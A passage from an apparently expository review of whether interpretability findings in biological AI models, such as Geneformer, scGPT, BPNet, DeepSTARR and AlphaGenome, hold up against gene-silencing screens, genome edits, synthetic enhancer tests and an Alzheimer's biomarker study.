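Geneformer and scGPT represent cells differently, so agreement between them would be some evidence that the links don't come from a quirk of one design. Kendiukhov grouped the links by the biological processes at each end, such as "cholesterol production → sterol production", and found 13,698 pairs in Geneformer and 3,511 in scGPT. The models shared 1,142 pairs, which is about a third of scGPT's but only a twelfth of Geneformer's. Chance would produce about 107 shared pairs.

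The standard for agreement is loose, since a pair counts as shared if each model has at least one link between features with those labels. Two models trained on similar collections of cells can also learn the same correlations. In the silencing screen, before the correction for chance, 57.3% of the predictions that both models supported had the right direction, compared with 56.4% of all the predictions. The difference should have been noticeably larger if agreement were a sign of real regulation.

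### Evidence from other groups

Kendiukhov is the sole author of these studies, but other researchers have reached related conclusions by different methods. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues (2025) tested the predictions of five foundation models and two other neural networks against deliberately simple rules, without examining the models' internal workings. For cells in which experimenters had changed two genes at once, one rule added the effects of changing each gene alone. If changing A lowers B by 1 unit and changing D lowers it by 0.5, the rule predicts that changing both lowers it by 1.5. The rule cannot represent a backup gene or a required partner, but none of the networks made more accurate predictions.

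This result helps answer whether the models lack knowledge of regulation or Kendiukhov looked for it in the wrong place, which his studies leave open, because looking in the wrong place would not make a model's own predictions worse. Posner and colleagues cite both lines of work as a cautionary tale. But the dispute over predictions is not quite settled. Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) note in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* that pretrained models show clearer gains on measures that allow for technical noise.

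Experiments by Zhang, Yang and Li suggest a simpler account of much of what these models calculate. They trained transformers similar to scGPT and tried to imitate the models' predictions of hidden genes with a short formula, which gave each gene a fixed starting value and adjusted that value using three numbers for the whole cell. After they allowed for dataset averages, the formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the transformers' predictions. The most important influence was the number of genes detected in the cell, which depends partly on how thoroughly the laboratory sequenced it (the sequencing depth). In scGPT itself, cell type mattered more, and the three numbers explained only 47% of the variation that the starting values did not. The rest could reflect finer biological knowledge, but a feature with a biological label could also be tracking sequencing depth.

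Zhang, Yang and Li also gave every detected gene in a cell the same value, which removed all information about how active each gene was. For 320 silenced genes, the models' representations of the cells still shifted about as consistently as before. A model's representation can therefore reflect a change in a cell largely through which genes are detectable. This may be why silencing most genes changed some feature in Geneformer, but silencing only a few produced changes that matched known targets.

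Two other groups have trained sparse autoencoders on single-cell models, with results that partly support Kendiukhov's labels. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) studied scGPT and scVI, a smaller model of another type. To find the genes behind a feature, they took a cell that activated it and a similar cell that did not. They copied one gene's reading at a time from the second cell to the first and measured how the feature changed. This method was better at identifying the genes that affected a feature than comparing gene activity between cells that activated the feature and cells that did not.

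An immunologist then examined 20 features and 20 single units from each model, without knowing which were which, and found the features easier to interpret. For nearly half of the features, neither the immunologist nor an automated enrichment test found an interpretation. Claye and colleagues found some similar features when they trained autoencoders on two separate collections of immune cells, though fewer for scGPT than for scVI.

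*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* covers scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation. The researchers found features for both biological and technical signals, and were able to reduce unwanted technical effects by altering features while preserving the main biological signal. These results are good evidence that the models use the features, and they support the concern that some features reflect the measurement process.

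### Models trained on perturbed cells

Kendiukhov recommends training models on the results of interventions, because training on undisturbed cells does little to make a model separate causes from correlations. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found some support for this. Giving a simple linear model information learned from atlases of undisturbed cells helped only slightly more than giving it random numbers, while information learned from another perturbation dataset helped more.

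Newer foundation models have begun to use such data. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) reports that the training data for Tahoe-x1 include Tahoe-100M, an atlas of drug-treated cells. It also reports that the decoder, the part of a model that converts its internal representation into predicted gene activity, still limits how reliably models predict the effects of perturbations. Kendiukhov's results don't cover models like Tahoe-x1, which may well contain more knowledge of gene regulation than Geneformer does.

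Better predictions would be encouraging, but a model trained on a silencing screen could achieve them by learning which genes respond to almost any silencing, which a gene's variance already helps predict. A more demanding test would be to silence genes absent from the training data and have the model predict which genes respond to each one but not to most others. A researcher would still have to show that ablating a proposed mechanism inside the model removes those particular predictions.

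### Does biology supply the ground truth that language lacks?

Some researchers recommend biological models as a testing ground for interpretability. Researchers can compare a circuit found in Geneformer with decades of experiments, but they often have nothing outside a language model to compare its circuits with. The claim that attention reveals regulatory networks was plausible, and the screens provided good reasons to doubt it that work on Geneformer alone could not have provided.

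"Ground truth" is too strong a term for the available evidence. A silencing screen records direct and indirect effects together, so if A affects a gene only through another gene, the screen could appear to confirm a false reading that A acts on it directly. If the cell has a backup for A, the screen could appear to refute a true reading. Reference databases list direct targets but omit many of them. Most of the usable data come from two cell lines, K562 and RPE1, and a link that is absent in K562, a leukaemia line, may exist in a developing heart.

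An interpretability method is supposed to describe a neural network, but even a perfect map of gene regulation would describe only cells. If Geneformer relied on a bystander gene, a good method would show this, and a researcher who judged the method against the gene-silencing screen would wrongly count it as an error. A method that ignored the network and copied its links from TRRUST would score higher. To test a method, researchers need networks whose workings they already know, such as the 600 that Sun and Toneva built to check lists of numbers.

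## New laboratory tests of mechanisms read from DNA-sequence models

Kendiukhov compared Geneformer with existing gene-silencing screens, which nobody had designed to test what he found in the model. A stronger test is to use a mechanism found in a model to predict the result of a new experiment, and then run the experiment. Some of the clearest examples come from models that take a stretch of DNA and predict which proteins will bind to it or how strongly it will activate a gene.

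Much of this work concerns *enhancers*, stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity, sometimes from far away. Enhancers contain *motifs*, short sequences that particular transcription factors bind to. Biologists already knew many motifs, but they disagreed about how much their order and spacing matter, because altering the order or spacing affected some enhancers and not others.

### A fixed causal direction

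Unlike a link between the activity of two genes, a link between DNA sequence and gene activity has only one plausible direction within a cell, because the sequence affects which genes are active but gene activity hardly ever changes the sequence. The bystander gene got its weight in the disease model because the regulator was missing or badly measured. That can't happen to a motif inside a sequence model's window, because the model receives every letter there without measurement noise.

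A model can still attribute one motif's effect to another. Suppose a factor binds with strength 2 wherever motif M is present, and M and a second motif, N, always occur together in the genome. A model that scores each motif as 1 and adds the scores fits the data perfectly. But it predicts that deleting N will halve the binding, when the deletion would change nothing in the cell.

Here, though, the decisive experiment is easy to define. A researcher can delete N from the model's input sequence and delete the same letters from the genome, so it is clear which intervention in the cell matches the one in the model. Laboratories can also synthesise thousands of sequences in which M and N occur separately. The main complication is that changing a few letters may accidentally create a new motif.

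*Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* used a sequence model to find influential motifs near the gene *IRF8*. Transcription factors from the same family recognise similar motifs, so finding an influential motif does not always identify the protein that binds there. The researchers therefore treated their matches between motifs and factors as unconfirmed until someone tested them.

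### BPNet and an edited genome

Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, carried this approach from training data through to edited cells. They studied four transcription factors, Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, that help keep mouse embryonic stem cells able to form any tissue. They pulled out each factor with the DNA it was touching, as in the contact test for factor A, and used an enzyme to trim the DNA back to the protein's edge. This located each factor's binding sites almost to the exact letter of DNA and gave 147,974 regions, each 1,000 letters long, where at least one factor was bound.

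They then trained BPNet, a network that scans DNA for short patterns and combines them in later layers, to predict how the binding signal was spread over each region. They also gave it measurements from a control experiment, so that it would not learn the method's own biases as effects of the sequence. On chromosomes left out of training, BPNet located the strongest signals about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding, with a rank correlation of 0.62, against 0.94 between repeats.

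To find the motifs, the researchers compared BPNet's output for a real sequence, x, with its output for a neutral reference, r, and divided the difference among the letters:

f(x) − f(r) = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here cᵢ is the credit given to letter i. A second program collected short stretches with high credit, aligned the similar ones and averaged them, which produced 51 motifs. Eighteen were unusually long, and most of those overlapped repeated DNA, mainly retrotransposons, which have copied themselves around the genome. The other 33 included many near-duplicates, so the researchers kept 11.

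Counting patterns in the genome is a poor way to find spacing rules. Two motifs can sit exactly the same distance apart at many sites because they were copied together in a repeat. One class of retrotransposon accounted for 83% of the most common distances between motifs.

Avsec and colleagues therefore used BPNet as a stand-in for the cell. They placed motif A in random sequences and recorded the predicted height of A's binding signal, h_A. They then added motif B at a distance d and recorded the new height, h_AB:

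effect of B on A = h_AB(d) / h_A

A value of 1 means that B has no effect. Using random sequences removes the motifs that normally surround A and B, but the result is still only BPNet's prediction. If BPNet had confused M with N during training, the same error would appear in this test.

A Sox2 motif increased the predicted binding of Nanog, most strongly within 35 letters, but a Nanog motif did not increase the binding of Sox2. The effect on Nanog also rose and fell about every 10.5 letters, which is one turn of the DNA helix. Nanog therefore seems to bind best when the two motifs are on the same side of the helix. The same pattern appeared in the distances between motifs in the genome and in the original binding measurements. The researchers could not tell whether the pattern came from contact between proteins or from the way DNA wraps around *nucleosomes*, the protein spools that package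 it.

For the laboratory test, the researchers chose a region of chromosome 10 with one Sox2 motif and one Nanog motif, and used CRISPR to change two letters in one motif or the other. They grew three separate cell lines for each edit and measured binding again. The results matched BPNet's predictions.

| Edit | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 motif disrupted | Lost at the motif | Almost lost near the edit and reduced at the Nanog motif |
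| Nanog motif disrupted | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif and reduced nearby |

The asymmetry makes this a good test. If the two factors merely tended to bind in the same places, we would have no reason to expect one edit to affect both and the other to affect only Nanog.

But the experiment covered only one region, which the researchers chose because it showed the pattern. By their coordinates, the two motifs start 122 letters apart, well beyond the range in which the predicted effect was strongest, and neither edit changed that distance. The experiment therefore supports the direction of influence and the cooperation between neighbouring Nanog sites, but it did not test the 10.5-letter rule. Inserting five letters between two nearby motifs would test it by moving one motif to the opposite side of the helix. If the rule is right, Nanog binding should fall, but it should stay close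 to its original level if ten or eleven letters are inserted instead, because the motif would then make a full turn and face its original side.

Later work is consistent with this asymmetry. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* used the same line of stem cells to train one model on binding and another on which DNA is open to proteins. The second model found the motifs for Oct4, Sox2, Klf4 and one other factor, but not the one for Nanog, as one would expect if Nanog mostly binds where other factors have already opened the DNA.

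BPNet is now in wide use. For *JASPAR 2026*, a new release of a standard motif database, researchers trained BPNet models on human binding datasets and published motifs for 240 factors after checking the motifs against binding measured outside living cells. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* built an intervention into the training data by training one model on data from normal immune cells and another on data from cells without the gene *MORC3*. Adding a large cluster of one motif reduced the predicted openness of the DNA only in the first model, which suggests that MORC3 closes such clusters.

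### DeepSTARR and thousands of mutations

Editing one region can't show how often a rule holds. De Almeida, Reiter and colleagues tested rules on a much larger scale in *DeepSTARR predicts enhancer activity from DNA sequence* (2021). DeepSTARR predicts how strongly a 249-letter DNA sequence activates a gene in cultured fruit fly cells. It was trained on data from an experiment that places fragments of the fly genome beside a test gene on small circles of DNA and measures the resulting RNA. Each fragment is separated from its usual neighbours, so they can't be the reason it is active.

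The full study, reprinted in de Almeida's doctoral thesis, covers *developmental* enhancers, which activate genes in particular cell types, and *housekeeping* enhancers, which serve genes that most cells need. On a chromosome left out of training, predictions correlated with measured activity at 0.68 for developmental enhancers and 0.74 for housekeeping enhancers. Repeats of the experiment correlated with each other only slightly better, at 0.73 and 0.76.

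The researchers then made 4,960 motif mutations in 856 developmental and 1,041 housekeeping enhancers. Mutating any of eight motifs that DeepSTARR associated with developmental enhancers substantially reduced the activity of those enhancers but not of housekeeping ones. Four housekeeping motifs showed the opposite pattern, and mutating control sequences of similar length had no effect.

DeepSTARR was less accurate about individual copies of a motif. In 57% of the enhancers with several copies of the same motif, one copy was at least twice as important as another. For 1,013 copies of the GATA motif, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.53, which accounts for about 28% of the variation. Part of the difference between copies comes from the adjacent letters. The researchers tested this rule directly by changing those letters in 47 enhancers with a strong and a weak GATA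 motif. Activity fell when they gave the strong copy the weak copy's two neighbouring letters on each side, and rose when they gave the weak copy the strong copy's neighbouring letters.

The evidence for spacing rules is less direct. DeepSTARR predicted that two GATA motifs work together better when they are not too close. As predicted, disrupting a GATA motif did more damage when another was more than 50 letters away than when one was within 25. But only 14 of the motifs tested had such a close neighbour. The researchers also compared different sites and mutated the motifs without moving them, so sites with close pairs may have differed in other ways. In human colon cancer cells, the distances between motifs explained an average of 8.2% of the variation in the effects of mutations, and the adjacent letters explained 13.7%. These rules seem to be real, but they leave most of the variation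 unexplained.

### Synthetic enhancers

Researchers can also test a model by using it to design enhancers that don't exist in nature. De Almeida and colleagues used DeepSTARR to score a billion random sequences, chose 249 that covered the full range from weak to strong, and measured them in fly cells. The correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.62. Testing only the most promising sequences would not have shown whether the model could distinguish strong enhancers from weak ones.

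Three of the synthetic sequences each contained two GATA motifs and two AP-1 motifs, yet their measured activity ranged from 0.87 to 630. The strongest followed the spacing rules that the researchers had extracted from DeepSTARR, and the other two did not.

Designing enhancers for a living embryo is harder, because each one has to be active in the right tissue. *Targeted design of synthetic enhancers for selected tissues in the Drosophila embryo* (2023) reports tests of 40 designs, eight for each of five fly tissues. Of the 40, 31 were active and 27 worked in the intended tissue. Those 27 included all 16 designs for muscle and the central nervous system, but only 11 of the 24 for the gut, the brain and the epidermis.

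In 2026, *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in the mouse embryo* extended the method to mammals. The researchers trained models on data showing which DNA is open in each tissue, fine-tuned them on enhancers that others had tested, and then assayed their own designs in mouse embryos. Their preprint, *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo*, explains that models trained only on cultured cells miss much of the variety of mammalian tissues.

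Like gain-of-function experiments, these successes show that a sequence is enough to activate a gene in one setting, but natural enhancers may work differently. For example, DeepSTARR predicts that ETS and SREBP motifs cooperate only when they are within 25 letters of each other. Fly enhancers with such close pairs do tend to be stronger, but these pairs are rare, so an enhancer designed by this rule would differ from most natural ones. Testing whether a particular gene depends on a rule requires editing that gene's own enhancer in place, as Avsec and colleagues did.

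A successful design is also stronger evidence that the network predicts well than that a researcher has explained it correctly. De Almeida and colleagues chose sequences by DeepSTARR's overall score, which may depend on patterns that their rules leave out. Comparing pairs of synthetic sequences that differ only in whether they follow a rule would test that rule more directly.

Some tests of synthetic enhancers use no cells. For one analysis, *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers* replaced a natural enhancer of the gene *IRF4* with synthetic ones in the DNA sequence given to Enformer, a model that takes in about 200,000 letters of DNA. The predicted activity of *IRF4* rose as the designs improved, but this shows only that Enformer's predictions agree with those of the model used to design the enhancers, which was trained on similar data.

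### AlphaGenome

*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model from Google DeepMind. AlphaGenome takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 sets of human measurements, including gene activity, protein binding and how cells cut and join RNA. It matched or beat the best other models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of genetic variants. These tests all used existing data, so they are evidence of the model's accuracy but not new tests of a mechanism.

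The paper does include one detailed reading. In some leukaemias, a small insertion of DNA switches on the cancer gene *TAL1* from 7,500 letters away. AlphaGenome correctly predicted the increase. When the researchers changed each nearby letter in the model's input, they found that the insertion creates a motif for the factor MYB, as a laboratory study had shown in 2014. They also found a second motif, resembling those that ETS factors recognise, that affected the predicted activity of *TAL1* only when the insertion was present. Its function is unknown, so disrupting it in leukaemia cells that carry the insertion would test the reading against a result that is not already in the literature.

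Laboratories have started to test AlphaGenome's predictions. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* combines these predictions with experiments on variants that may change the activity of *RHD*, a blood-group gene.

*Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* compares an earlier model of immune cells with a finer one that makes predictions for individual DNA letters. The finer model's readings included 23 groups of motifs that the earlier model had largely missed. A motif's absence from a reading is therefore weak evidence that the cell doesn't use it.

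### Predicting differences between people

A model that has learned how DNA controls genes should be able to predict from people's genomes how their gene activity differs. *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) tested four leading models this way. The models explained little of the variation between people and often got the direction of a variant's effect wrong. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* (Sasse and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem with direction in data from 839 people and traced it to models that had not learned well enough how motifs combine.

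A model can get the direction of a variant's effect wrong and still look accurate by the usual measures. Suppose each copy of a variant raises a gene's activity by 1, so that people with zero, one or two copies have activities of 10, 11 and 12. If the model predicts 10, 9.5 and 9, its correlation with the truth across people is −1. But an error of at most 3 hardly affects the correlation across genes whose activities range from 0 to 1,000. Models such as Enformer learn from one reference genome, so their training rewards them for predicting differences between genes but not between people.

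AlphaGenome has improved on this, but not by enough to settle the matter. On variants that statistical studies have linked to gene activity, its AUROC for predicting the direction of the effect was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi, the previous best model. At a score cutoff where 90% of predicted directions are correct, AlphaGenome covers 41% of these variants and Borzoi covers 19%. AlphaGenome is much worse at predicting the size of an effect. The rank correlation between predicted and observed sizes, ignoring direction, was 0.10. Avsec and colleagues (2026) had not tested AlphaGenome on whole personal genomes, which they call a known weakness of such models.

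Another approach is to train on many people's genomes. In *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025) found that pairing each set of measurements with the genome it came from made predictions of variants' effects more accurate. In *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* (May 2026), Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues still treated poor performance across individuals as the problem to solve.

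*Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* reports that fine-tuning Enformer on the activity of about 300 genes in blood samples from 670 people improved predictions for new people but not for new genes. If the model had learned general rules about motifs, those rules should have helped with new genes too. It may instead have learned which variants go with high or low activity at each gene. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant that has no effect on a gene's activity can predict it as well as the variant that changes it, much as the bystander gene predicts disease.

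These failures are consistent with the BPNet experiment. He and colleagues note that models predict a variant's local effects better than its effects on gene activity, which can depend on distant enhancers. BPNet predicted binding within a few hundred letters of an edit. A model-derived explanation of why a protein binds at a site therefore deserves more trust than one of why a gene is active.

Comparing a person's two copies of a gene removes some of the difficulty, since both are exposed to the same diet, drugs and disease. *Mapping functional non-coding variation in individual human genomes* used such comparisons with deep learning models to identify a variant that appears to change the activity of the gene *PIK3R5* by disrupting a motif in a distant enhancer. But neighbouring variants on the same copy are inherited together, so separating their effects would require editing the DNA.

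### The Alzheimer's marker

The fragment-length marker that Goodfire and Prima Mente reported in January 2026 also began with a pattern read from a model. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes using a sparse autoencoder and an estimate of each feature's influence to find nine features behind most of the model's decisions. All nine closely tracked fragment length, which surprised Goodfire because it had expected chemical marks on the DNA to matter most.

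The researchers then calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidates. They repeatedly resampled the training data from 81 people and kept the 11 candidates that proved useful in at least 90% of the resamples. The test group was 25 people from a separate study.

| What the simple classifier used | AUROC in the test group | 95% confidence interval |
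|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Chemical marks on the DNA | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some information about who has the disease, but the group was too small to show how much. The intervals overlap so widely that the claim to outperform earlier kinds of marker is tentative. The final classifier scored 0.51 on Parkinson's patients, which Goodfire takes as a sign that it may be specific to Alzheimer's. It might also have scored this low because another laboratory had handled the blood differently.

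The argument from fixed causal direction doesn't apply to fragment length, which is not set before the disease begins. Alzheimer's might change how DNA breaks up when cells die, or patients and healthy people might differ in something else that affects fragment length, such as medication or how long their blood samples wait before processing. Goodfire acknowledges that the signal could be an artefact of data collection, and said in January that validation in larger groups was under way.

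Such a study should fix the classifier in advance and process all the blood in the same way, without telling the laboratory who is ill. Testing the mechanism requires a different experiment. Goodfire suggests that faulty packaging of DNA in diseased cells produces unusually short fragments. Researchers could disturb the packaging in cultured human neurons, let some of the cells die, and check whether the DNA they release is shorter in the regions that the classifier uses. They would also need to show that Alzheimer's disturbs the packaging in the same way.
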